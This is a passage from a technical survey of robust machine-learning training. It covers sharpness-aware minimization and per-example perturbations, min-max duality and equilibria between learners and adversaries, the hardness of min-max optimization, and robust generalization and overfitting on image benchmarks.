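The original justification for SAM is a generalisation bound. With high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of θ, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the proof concerns random perturbations, and that replacing their average effect with the worst case only loosens the bound. Taking a separate maximum for each group loosens it further. Judged by the bound, random perturbations should therefore work better than the whole-dataset maximum, which should work better than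 groups of 128. Their experiments suggest the reverse order.

Flatness doesn't reliably predict test error either. Among networks with zero training error, they found that one trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained in the ordinary way with batches of 128. The flatter network had the higher test error, 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. The worst perturbation for an example x lowers its margin by ρ‖x‖, whatever the weights are. Two classifiers with the same margins on the training data are therefore equally sharp at m = 1, even if one does better on new data.

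Another possibility, which is partly true, is that a single gradient step finds the maximum more accurately for a small group. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and groups of 1,024, a 100-step search raised the loss up to ten times as much as one step did. But training with ten steps did not noticeably improve test error. On CIFAR-10 it only moved the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05.

The last candidate explanation was batch normalisation, which is known to regularise more strongly with smaller groups. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced it with group normalisation, which treats each example separately, and groups of four examples still did clearly better than groups of 256.

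They suggested instead that small groups change which solution training reaches. They proved a version of this for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. When there are more coefficients than examples, many settings fit the data perfectly. Every example's gradient is zero at such a setting, so SAM's perturbation vanishes there for every m, and any effect must come from the path training takes. SAM's path leads to sparser solutions, which have fewer large coefficients. This effect is typically about n times stronger when each example has its own perturbation than when all n examples share one. Sparse solutions generalise better when only a few inputs matter. The theorem does not cover ordinary deep networks.

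### A penalty on gradient variance

Luo and colleagues attribute the effect of m to the noise in gradients computed from small groups. The argument is simplest for the unnormalised variant. Let L be the average loss over the training set, L_B the average loss over a random group B of m examples, and g the gradient of L_B.

1. At the perturbed weights θ + ρg, the group's gradient is approximately g + ρHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_B, called the Hessian.
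2. This is the gradient of L_B + (ρ/2)‖g‖², so each update lowers the group's loss and also penalises the squared length of its gradient.
3. Averaged over random groups, ‖g‖² equals ‖∇L‖² + (tr V)/m. Here V is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and its trace, tr V, is the sum of the variances of their components.

On average, then, training descends

L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m) tr V.

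The last term penalises differences between the examples' gradients, and it doubles when m halves. In the dataset with gradients of +3 and −3, the average gradient is 0 and tr V is 9, so the last term is 4.5ρ at m = 1, 0.56ρ at m = 8 and 0.035ρ at m = 128. The term disappears when the perturbation is computed from the whole dataset, because there is no sampling noise. Its absence fits the poor results in the first row of the table.

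It also fits the experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who approximated the whole-dataset version by taking the perturbation from one batch and the update from another. Because the two batches are independent, their noise cancels on average in the product Hg and leaves no penalty on variance.

Splitting a batch of 128 into 16 groups of eight and averaging their gradients gives the stronger penalty of small groups. Training with batches of eight would give the same penalty, but with noisier updates.

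To test the account, Luo and colleagues started training from a network that fitted its training data but generalised badly. With smaller groups, the gradient variance fell faster and test accuracy recovered sooner. They also argue that lower variance should help in general, because V is close to the Hessian near a minimum when the loss is a negative log-likelihood such as cross-entropy. A smaller tr V then means less total curvature. This argument again relies on flatness, which had already failed to rank some networks correctly, although those tests measured the worst nearby loss, not total curvature.

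Other work gives mixed support. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) splits SAM's perturbation into the full gradient and the noise specific to the batch. Using only the full gradient made generalisation worse, while using only the noise improved it. *EMASAM* (2026) uses a moving average to keep the perturbation's direction stable, which also eliminates the extra backward pass. It reports that the change preserves SAM's generalisation, which is surprising if batch noise is the source of the benefit.

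*Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (Li, Zhang and He, 2024) offers a different explanation for models that multiply two sets of weights together. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves such a model's output unchanged, but lopsided weights are harder to train. SAM pushes the two sets towards equal size. When the loss depends on the inner product of the two sets, the strength of this push depends on the absolute value of the loss's average derivative. Splitting a batch into groups replaces that value with the average of the groups' absolute derivatives, which is at least as large. The arithmetic is the same as for +3 and −3, but the benefit comes from balanced weights instead of lower gradient variance.

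### What remains approximate for standard SAM

Standard SAM divides by the length of the gradient, so its penalty is ρ times the average of ‖g‖, without the square. This average has no simple formula in terms of V. Luo and colleagues prove only that it lies between two limits:

‖∇L‖ ≤ E‖g‖ ≤ √(‖∇L‖² + (tr V)/m).

The upper limit rises as m falls, but that alone doesn't show that the penalty rises. They prove that it does when the gradients of single examples follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. The triangle inequality gives a similar result without this assumption. If a group splits into equal smaller groups, the length of its gradient is at most the average length of the smaller groups' gradients, so the penalty cannot fall when groups are split. How much it rises depends on the distribution of the gradients.

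The formulas for both variants also assume a small learning rate and ignore terms of order ρ² and above. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived the next term for standard SAM, which penalises the curvature of the loss along the batch gradient. This penalty would reduce the maximum curvature if the gradient pointed along the most curved direction, but they found that the two directions are often poorly aligned in practice. SAM may therefore reduce sharpness less than one would expect from its name.

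The difference between the variants probably matters little for the explanation, since they perform almost equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a test error of 3.94% for standard SAM and 4.15% for the unnormalised variant on CIFAR-10, and 19.22% and 19.30% on CIFAR-100.

### Why separate weight perturbations are slow

Perturbing each input separately adds little overhead because a network layer can still multiply the whole batch by one weight matrix in a single operation. Perturbing the weights separately for each example gives every example its own matrix, so the examples can no longer share that operation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, state that a batch of N examples then requires 2N forward and 2N backward passes, each on a different copy of the model. SAM with one perturbation per batch requires only two forward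 and two backward passes.

The total arithmetic is about the same in either case, because every example goes through the network twice. Smaller groups take longer because graphics processors are inefficient when handling only a few examples at a time. In the CIFAR-100 table, halving the group size nearly doubles the time per epoch.

The computing time added by separate perturbations depends on the hardware. When training already spreads each batch over many processors, using a separate perturbation on each one adds no computing time, and the processors don't have to exchange gradients before perturbing the weights. Using a separate perturbation for each group of examples smaller than one processor's share is still slow.

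SAM may also work when used for only part of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched from ordinary training to SAM for roughly the last 10% of epochs and still got a significant improvement. When they started with SAM on CIFAR-100 and switched to ordinary training within the first 70% of epochs, the final network was no better than one trained without SAM.

Even one perturbation per batch can make fine-tuning a language model much slower. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT-1.3B using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On one question-answering task, SAM took 3.54 times as long as LoRA alone, partly because it needed higher numerical precision. Their alternative balances the two LoRA matrices without perturbing any weights, and took 1.03 times as long. The better version of their method averaged 79.2 across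 six tasks, compared with 78.4 for SAM and 77.6 for LoRA alone.

### Reweighting as a cheaper substitute

δ-SAM takes less computation than perturbing the model weights separately for each example. It uses one perturbation per batch but gives some examples more influence over its direction. Zhou and colleagues derive the example weights by assuming that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient gᵢ, by an amount aᵢ. The training signal from separate perturbations then points along the sum of aᵢ‖gᵢ‖gᵢ. δ-SAM perturbs the model weights in this direction, so examples with steep and strongly curved losses count more. It estimates each example's weight from its loss at θ and at two points on opposite sides of θ. These points lie along one random direction shared by the whole batch, so the estimates take three forward passes.

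They fine-tuned BERT on two small datasets of sentence pairs, where separate perturbations were still affordable. The worst-case loss below allows each example its own weight perturbation, and accuracy is the median of five runs:

| Training method | MRPC, worst-case loss | MRPC, accuracy | RTE, worst-case loss | RTE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.93 | 84.6% | 2.97 | 67.9% |
| SAM, one per batch | 0.62 | 86.8% | 0.78 | 68.6% |
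| δ-SAM | 0.59 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 69.3% |
| One per example | 0.50 | 88.2% | 0.65 | 70.0% |

Reweighting closed only about a quarter of the gap in worst-case loss between SAM and separate perturbations, but half the gap in accuracy. Reweighting took about 18% longer than SAM on average. With batches of 16, separate perturbations took about seven times as long as δ-SAM. *FairSAM* (2025) combines the same weights with information about group membership to make classification of corrupted images fairer.

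Luo and colleagues propose a simpler rule, reweighted SAM (RW-SAM), based on their account of gradient variance. Near the end of training the average gradient is small, so an example with a large gradient adds a lot of noise. RW-SAM gives example i a weight proportional to exp(λ‖gᵢ‖), after rescaling the gradient norms within the batch. This is the exponential rule from KL reweighting, except that it uses gradient norms instead of losses and multiplies by λ instead of dividing by it. The weights affect only the perturbation, and the update still uses the unweighted average over the batch.

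To estimate the gradient lengths, RW-SAM shifts every weight up or down at random by a tiny amount and measures how much each example's loss changes. The squared change, divided by the squared step, equals ‖gᵢ‖² on average. This takes one extra forward pass, or about a sixth more computation than SAM.

The rule comes from an adversary that chooses both the example weights and a shared perturbation. This problem has no exact closed-form solution because the weighted gradients can cancel, so Luo and colleagues instead maximise the weighted average of the gradients' lengths, which ignores cancellation. Gradients of +3 and −3, for example, have the same length and get the same weight, so their weighted sum is still zero, whereas perturbing each example separately would give a penalty of 3ρ. Reweighting can therefore imitate perturbing smaller groups separately only when some gradients are longer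 than others.

The gains in test accuracy were consistent but small:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | SAM | RW-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.91% | 78.90% | 79.31% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.55% | 80.31% | 80.83% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.55% | 83.25% | 83.52% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.67% | 77.16% | 77.37% |

On the first row's network, RW-SAM was about as accurate as SAM with groups of 64 and took 15.2 seconds per epoch instead of 26.4. Its accuracy was still 1.4 points below that of SAM with groups of eight, so it achieved less than a quarter of the gain that groups of eight give over whole batches.

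RW-SAM's largest improvement came with wrong labels. After Luo and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 46.5% for ordinary training, 37.7% for SAM and 53.2% for RW-SAM. Mislabelled examples often have large gradients, so they probably dominate RW-SAM's perturbation, but they get no extra weight in the update, whereas a reweighting adversary would give them more. SAM's results with wrong labels vary between studies. At the same noise level but with a different network, Foret and colleagues found 77.9% for SAM and 26.2% for ordinary training. The stopping point may explain some of the difference, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM also begins to fit wrong labels if trained for long enough.

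## Whether learner or adversary moves first

So far the learner has committed to a model first, and the adversary has chosen its attack after seeing the model. This is the order in min over θ of max over Q. In max over Q of min over θ, the adversary commits to an attack first and the learner fits a model to it. Who moves first is a separate choice from where the average goes, so either player can move first whether the adversary perturbs each example separately, perturbs them all in the same way, or picks a whole distribution.

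### Why moving second is never a disadvantage

Write L(θ, Q) for the expected loss of model θ under attack Q.

1. For any model θ′ and any attack Q′, min over θ of L(θ, Q′) ≤ L(θ′, Q′) ≤ max over Q of L(θ′, Q).
2. The left end does not depend on θ′, and the right end does not depend on Q′. Choosing Q′ to make the left end as large as possible, and θ′ to make the right end as small as possible, gives

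max over Q of min over θ of L(θ, Q) ≤ min over θ of max over Q of L(θ, Q).

This inequality is called weak duality, and the difference between the two sides is the duality gap. The gap can be as large as the losses allow. Suppose there are two models and two attacks, with these losses:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the learner moves first, the adversary picks the attack that beats the chosen model, so the loss is 1. The loss is 0 if the adversary moves first, because the learner then picks the model that resists the chosen attack.

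The gap disappears if both players may randomise and the second mover knows the first mover's probabilities but not the draw. If the learner uses model 1 with probability p, its expected loss is 1 − p under attack 1 and p under attack 2. The learner minimises the larger of these by choosing p = 1/2, which makes both 1/2. By the same calculation, an adversary that moves first can guarantee the same expected loss by using each attack half the time.

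There is also a gap in the group DRO example with three models, whose losses on two groups were (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The value is 0.6 if the learner moves first and 0.5 if the adversary fixes the group weights first. If the learner moves first but picks between the first two models with equal probability, its expected loss is also 0.5.

### What the minimax theorem requires

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, in the form used here, guarantees that the gap is zero if both sets of moves are convex and compact, and the loss is continuous, convex in the learner's move and concave in the adversary's. A set of moves is convex if any blend of two permitted moves is also permitted. For numerical parameters, compact means closed and bounded. Under these conditions there is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium is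 *pure* if neither player randomises and *mixed* otherwise.

The theorem applies to the randomised two-by-two game because the probabilities form a convex, compact set and the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example in which the order of moves matters. The learner picks x and the adversary picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². If the learner moves first, its best choice is x = 1/2 and the loss is 1/4. If the adversary moves first, the learner copies y and the loss is 0. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because the loss, though convex in x as required, is also convex in y, where it should be concave. If the adversary moves first but chooses y = 0 or y = 1 with equal probability, the learner's best reply to that distribution is x = 1/2 and the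 loss is 1/4, the same as when the learner moves first.

Compactness matters as well. Suppose each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. The player who moves second can win almost every time, even against an opponent who randomises, by naming a large enough number.

Neural networks fail the convexity condition because their loss is not convex in the parameters. For example, consider a network with parameters (u, v) that outputs u · v · x and should output x. The parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function. Without a size limit, the set of parameters isn't compact either.

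### Convex ambiguity sets

The adversary's objective becomes concave when the adversary chooses distributions instead of individual perturbations, because the expected loss E_Q[ℓ] is linear in Q, however irregular the network is. The only other requirement on the adversary's side is that the ambiguity set be convex and compact. Balls defined by an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance are convex, because a mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball. The set of shifted copies of P that a shared perturbation can produce is usually not convex, because an equal mixture of two shifted copies is generally not a shifted copy.

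Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the set of distributions the adversary can choose from is convex and compact for the usual per-example attack, where no input moves further than ε. Against a fixed model, the adversary gains nothing by splitting the mass of one input between several positions. Splitting can help when the adversary moves first, because the learner then cannot prepare for a single known position.

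### Equilibria between classifiers and attacks

If the learner can randomise over models, the game has the same value whichever side moves first. Meunier and colleagues proved this for any loss that is non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The adversary always has an optimal distribution, but the learner may only be able to approach its optimum unless the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. The result also holds for other compact Wasserstein ambiguity sets.

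Their example has two equally common classes on a line. All of class −1 is at 0, while half of class +1 is at −1 and half is at 1. The adversary can move any point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other predicts +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each has an error rate of 1/4 on clean data and 1 under attack. If the learner picks one of them at random for each prediction, the error rate under attack falls to 3/4. The adversary can still move all of class +1 to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But it has to move each point of class −1 to one side or the other, where only one of the classifiers is wrong.

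In this game the adversary's best strategy is to send class −1 left or right with equal probability. If the learner knew the class would move right, it could switch to the first classifier and cut the error to 1/2.

Adding classifiers can make randomisation unnecessary. In the same example, a classifier that always predicts −1 has an error rate of 1/2 whatever the adversary does. The adversary can guarantee an error rate of 1/2 by moving every point to 0, where the classes are indistinguishable. Neither player randomises, so this is a pure equilibrium, and its error rate is lower than the 3/4 that the two original classifiers can achieve.

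Pydi and Jog proved that a pure equilibrium exists for two-class problems in Euclidean space when the learner may use any measurable decision region and the loss counts errors. If the classes are equally common, the value of the game is (1 − D)/2, where D is the smallest total variation distance the adversary can create between them. In more general spaces, their proof requires every two inputs to have a midpoint, where the adversary can make examples of opposite classes meet. Under that condition, the value is the same whichever player moves first and an approximate equilibrium exists, but an optimal classifier is not guaranteed. They could not use the usual minimax theorem because the average of two decision regions is generally not a decision region.

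*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) seems to contradict this result. It finds no pure equilibrium and shows that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. According to Pydi and Jog, the results differ because the adversary in that game incurs a penalty that depends on its attack, whereas the adversary in their own game can make any move up to ε without penalty.

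Neither positive result implies that a single trained neural network is at an equilibrium. A network of fixed size can't represent every decision region, and a randomised defence has to keep several networks. Finding the best probabilities for mixing L trained networks is a convex problem. Meunier and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly attacks the current mixture and shifts probability towards the networks that did better against the attack. With exact attacks and losses between 0 and 1, the best mixture found in T steps is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum, or within 0.04 for four networks and 10,000 steps.

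They also trained the networks themselves, using mixtures of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The mixtures were more than 1 percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. But training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and cautioned against precise conclusions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

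### Minimax theorems for surrogate losses

Training minimises a surrogate loss, so a theorem about errors does not directly describe it. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, connect the two with two minimax theorems. One extends Pydi and Jog's theorem to data without a density. The other covers surrogates φ(m) of the margin m that are continuous, non-increasing and approach zero as m grows. In both, the learner may choose any Borel measurable function. Because the optimal value is the same whichever side moves first, some worst-case attack turns the robust problem into an ordinary classification problem on the attacked data. Arguments about ordinary surrogates then apply at each attacked input.

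A surrogate loss φ is *adversarially consistent* if driving its worst-case average to its minimum always drives the worst-case error to its minimum too. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this holds for every data distribution exactly when the average of φ(m) and φ(−m) is less than φ(0) for some m. No convex loss, including the logistic loss, meets this condition.

In their counterexample, both classes are uniformly distributed on the same ball, and the adversary can move any point to any other point in it. Predicting one class everywhere gives the lowest possible error, 50%. A function that equals 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has an error of 100%, because the adversary can move every example to a point where the function has the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking both values towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily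 close to the minimum while the error stays at 100%.

This distribution is unusual. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for data with a density, a typical convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. This holds for two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with equal variances when ε is less than half the distance between their means.

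Consistency does not determine how quickly the worst-case error approaches its minimum as the worst-case surrogate loss approaches its own. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds the excess worst-case error in terms of the excess worst-case surrogate loss, where "excess" means the amount above the minimum. For adversarially consistent losses, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. The bound is also linear for convex losses if, after the optimal attack, the probability of either class stays a fixed distance from one half at almost every input.

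The constant in the corresponding bound for ordinary classification depends heavily on this distance. With logistic loss, it is about 2.7 if the likelier class always has a probability of at least 0.9, but about 50 if the minimum is 0.6. An attack that brings the classes together can therefore make a small surrogate loss much less informative about errors. Another bound covers any distribution for which the loss is consistent, but its form depends on the distribution.

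These theorems assume that both players use the same loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also presents a non-zero-sum version of adversarial training, in which the players use different losses.

### Training against a fixed attack

Generating adversarial examples once and then training on them solves the weaker problem. For any fixed attack Q′,

min over θ of L(θ, Q′) ≤ max over Q of min over θ of L(θ, Q) ≤ min over θ of max over Q of L(θ, Q).

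A low loss on stored attacks does not show that the model will withstand new ones. In the two-by-two game, training against attack 1 produces model 1, with a loss of 0. If the adversary then switches to attack 2, the loss rises to 1.

Training against the adversary's equilibrium strategy can also fail, even when the duality gap is zero. If the adversary mixes the two attacks equally, both models and any mixture of them have an expected loss of 1/2, so nothing in training favours the even mixture. A learner that settles on model 1 has a loss of 1 once the adversary responds. The equilibrium attack leads to the robust model only when that model is the learner's unique best response.

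### When alternating best responses cycle

Recomputing the attack helps, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. In the two-by-two game, if each player always chooses the best answer to the other's last move, they cycle forever. The adversary answers model 1 with attack 2, the learner switches to model 2, the adversary switches to attack 1, and the learner returns to model 1.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with a linear classifier. The labels y are +1 and −1, and the features are independent given the label. Feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. The learner minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w · x), plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights w. The adversary can change each feature by up to ε. A feature is *non-robust* if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because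 the adversary can then move its class means to or past zero.

The worst perturbation is −yε times the sign of each weight, so every example in a class can receive the same shift. Suppose a feature has μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3:

1. If its weight is positive, the adversary lowers the feature by 0.3 in class +1 and raises it by 0.3 in class −1. The mean in class +1 becomes −0.2.
2. The learner fits the attacked data and gives the feature a negative weight.
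3. The adversary reverses the shift, so the mean in class +1 becomes 0.4.
4. The learner makes the weight positive again.

Each round of training changes the weights by at least the combined length of the weights on non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge for a family of distributions with one robust feature and many non-robust ones. The proof assumes that ε is more than twice the mean of every non-robust feature, that variances are bounded, and that the number of non-robust features and the penalty are both large enough.

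The same game has a pure equilibrium. The adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, which is 0.1 in the example, rather than by the maximum allowed shift of 0.3. The feature then carries no information about the label on average, so the learner gives it a weight of zero. Changing that feature then has no effect on the loss, so the adversary has no reason to deviate. Balcan and colleagues also proved that the learner chooses this model in every equilibrium, because the penalty makes the learner's best response unique.

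For a linear model, the learner can reach a robust solution without alternating with the adversary. Substituting the worst perturbation into the hinge loss gives max(0, 1 − y w · x + ε‖w‖₁), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Minimising this loss plus the penalty gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. In an experiment on synthetic data, the weights from alternating training kept fluctuating, while those from direct minimisation were more stable. The model from alternating training classified all clean test examples correctly, but was not certifiably robust on any of them.

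The theorem assumes that the learner solves its problem completely between attacks, whereas standard adversarial training takes only one small step before searching for new attacks. In this linear game the worst-case loss is convex in w, so these small steps would converge if their size shrank at a suitable rate, even though individual steps could raise the loss. The cycling result therefore applies most directly to procedures that train for a long time on each batch of attacks. With neural networks, neither approach is guaranteed to converge.

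Averaging the learner's choices over rounds can recover an equilibrium from some cycles. In the two-by-two game, the learner uses each model half the time, which matches the equilibrium probabilities. For neural networks, this would mean storing models from different rounds and choosing among them at random, because averaging their weights can produce a much worse network.

### How hard local solutions are to find

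Small steps can also cycle or spiral outwards. For example, the loss could be xy, with the learner changing x to lower it and the adversary changing y to raise it. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step moves them about 0.5% farther from the equilibrium at x = y = 0. This loss is convex in x and concave in y, so other methods can solve the problem easily. Without those properties, finding even a local solution can be hard for every method.

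A local solution here is a point where neither player can improve much by a small move. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, compare how many queries different problems need, where each query returns the loss and its gradient at one point. Here d is the number of variables per player, t is the tolerance, and the losses are smooth:

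| Loss | Solution sought | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex for the learner, concave for the adversary | Global | Polynomial in d and log(1/t) |
| Non-convex, no adversary | Local | About 1/t² |
| Non-convex for the learner, concave for the adversary | Local | Polynomial in d and 1/t |
| Non-convex for the learner, non-concave for the adversary | Local | Exponential in d or 1/t |

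Training a smooth network against an adversary that reweights the examples belongs in the third row, because the weighted loss is linear in the weights. Training with a transport penalty also belongs there if the penalty is strong enough to make the inner problem concave. Adversarial training with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel generally belongs in the last row.

The results in the last row came in stages. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that deciding whether a global equilibrium exists is NP-hard. Approximate local equilibria always exist when the players' moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete when each player's permitted moves depend on the other's. PPAD problems always have a solution, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They include finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games. The PPAD-completeness result did not cover robust training, because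 the permitted perturbations there normally don't depend on the model's parameters.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that finding a local min-max solution is still PPAD-hard when neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice. Many hardness proofs for equilibria make one player imitate the other. This is difficult in a zero-sum game, because rewarding one player for staying close rewards the other for moving away. Earlier proofs used joint constraints to keep the players close. The new proof instead combines two hard problems so that any local solution solves at least one of them.

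PPAD-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if PPAD contains problems that no fast algorithm can solve, which is widely believed but unproven. The exponential bound in the table does not depend on this assumption, and it holds even if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.

The problem remains hard for simpler losses. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) studies quadratic losses, and Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) report in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard for these too. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves studied smooth losses with one variable per player and proved that the problem is hard for CLS, a smaller class that includes finding stationary points by gradient descent. Any deterministic query-based method needs a number of queries at least proportional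 to 1/√t, where t is the tolerance, so making the tolerance a hundred times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.

Minimisation avoids the worst of this because each sufficiently small descent step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress and the steps cannot cycle. With two opposing players, one player's progress can undo the other's, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni's result suggests that, in general, no other measure of progress can replace the loss.

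The lower bounds concern specially constructed functions, so they don't show that a typical network is this hard to train. Also, at a local solution the adversary has reached only a local maximum, which may be lower than the true worst case.

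## How per-example robustness carries over to new data

Even solving the training problem exactly would minimise the worst-case loss only on the training examples. In use, the model must classify new examples, on which the worst-case loss can be far higher. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks. The network fitted the training set almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

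One can treat adversarial training as ordinary training with a modified loss. This loss depends on the model's outputs throughout a ball around each example, not just at the example itself, and the worst point in the ball moves as the parameters change. Two models that agree on almost every input can therefore have very different worst-case losses.

### A sample-size gap between two Gaussian classes

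Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap exists in a simple problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yμ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector μ is unknown to the learner and has length √d, so its coordinates typically have size 1. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

A single training example is enough for good clean accuracy. The learner sets w = yx and classifies new inputs by the sign of w · x:

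1. On a new example, the score y(w · x) averages about d.
2. Its standard deviation is σ‖w‖, or roughly σ²√d when σ is well above 1. Because σ² is at most a constant times √d, the average can stay several standard deviations above zero in any dimension.
3. An adversary that changes each coordinate by up to ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of w. With one example, these entries are mostly noise and average about 0.8σ in size. The attack then lowers the score by about 0.8εσd, which exceeds d once ε is above 1.25/σ.

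Averaging yx over n examples keeps the signal and divides the noise in w by √n. The table shows approximate results for σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 1/4:

| Dimensions | Clean error, one example | Error under attack, one example | Examples for 1% error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | below 0.01% | 53% | 3 |
| 10⁶ | below 0.01% | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 10⁸ | below 0.01% | nearly 100% | 117 |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this averaging classifier needs at most on the order of ε²√d examples, for ε up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. When the noise is a constant times d^(1/4) and there are fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm's expected error under attack is at least nearly 50%, essentially no better than giving every input the same label.

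The proof of the lower bound draws μ at random from a Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is some vector m. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of class +1 are centred on m and those of class −1 on −m. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both classes are then centred on zero, and the learner can't use the examples it has seen to distinguish them. With few examples, the coordinates of m are small enough to allow this attack.

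This attack uses one shift per class and does not depend on the classifier. The lower bound therefore also holds for a distribution-level adversary that can only move the class means by up to ε per coordinate. In this problem, the robust learner needs more data because it has to estimate μ more precisely, not because the adversary can choose a separate perturbation for each example.

The gap depends on the data and the kind of model. In a second problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel. Linear classifiers again need many examples to resist attacks, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

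### Robust predictors from outside the class

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, ordinary learning succeeds with enough examples, and the learner can choose the member of the class with the fewest training errors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that choosing a member of the class can fail under attack. A learner that always outputs a member of the class is called *proper*. They constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples, even when some member of the class is perfectly robust on the data.

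The construction starts from points whose ε-balls don't overlap, all with the label +1:

1. For each subset of the points, define a classifier that answers +1 everywhere except at one private spot in the ball of each point in the subset. No two classifiers share a spot.
2. The VC dimension is at most 1. Labelling two points in all four ways would take one classifier that answers −1 at both and another that answers −1 only at the first, and these two would share a spot.
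3. Under attack, each classifier fails on exactly the points in its subset. The worst-case errors can therefore form every possible pattern, however many points there are.

Now suppose we keep only the classifiers with weak spots near exactly a third of the points, and the data come from an unknown two thirds. The classifier whose weak spots are all near the remaining third is robust on all the data. But a learner that has seen only half of the points the data can include can't tell which others the data can include, so it will probably pick a classifier with weak spots near some of those.

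A majority vote among any three of the classifiers is robust on every point, although it is not a member of the class. At most one of the three outputs −1 on any input, so the vote is +1 everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues proved that when the VC dimension is finite, a suitable vote among classifiers can always achieve robustness that carries over to new data. Their learner fits robust classifiers to small subsets of the training data and combines them by boosting, which concentrates on the perturbed inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. In general, the bound on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers it grows roughly with the square. The negative result relies on a specially built class of classifiers, so it does not show that neural networks need such votes.

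### Robust overfitting

Large networks can usually train until they fit all their data without losing accuracy on new data, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training behaves differently. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they repeated the standard CIFAR-10 experiment with a 10-step PGD attack and measured the test error under attack throughout training. The error reached a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the worst-case training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

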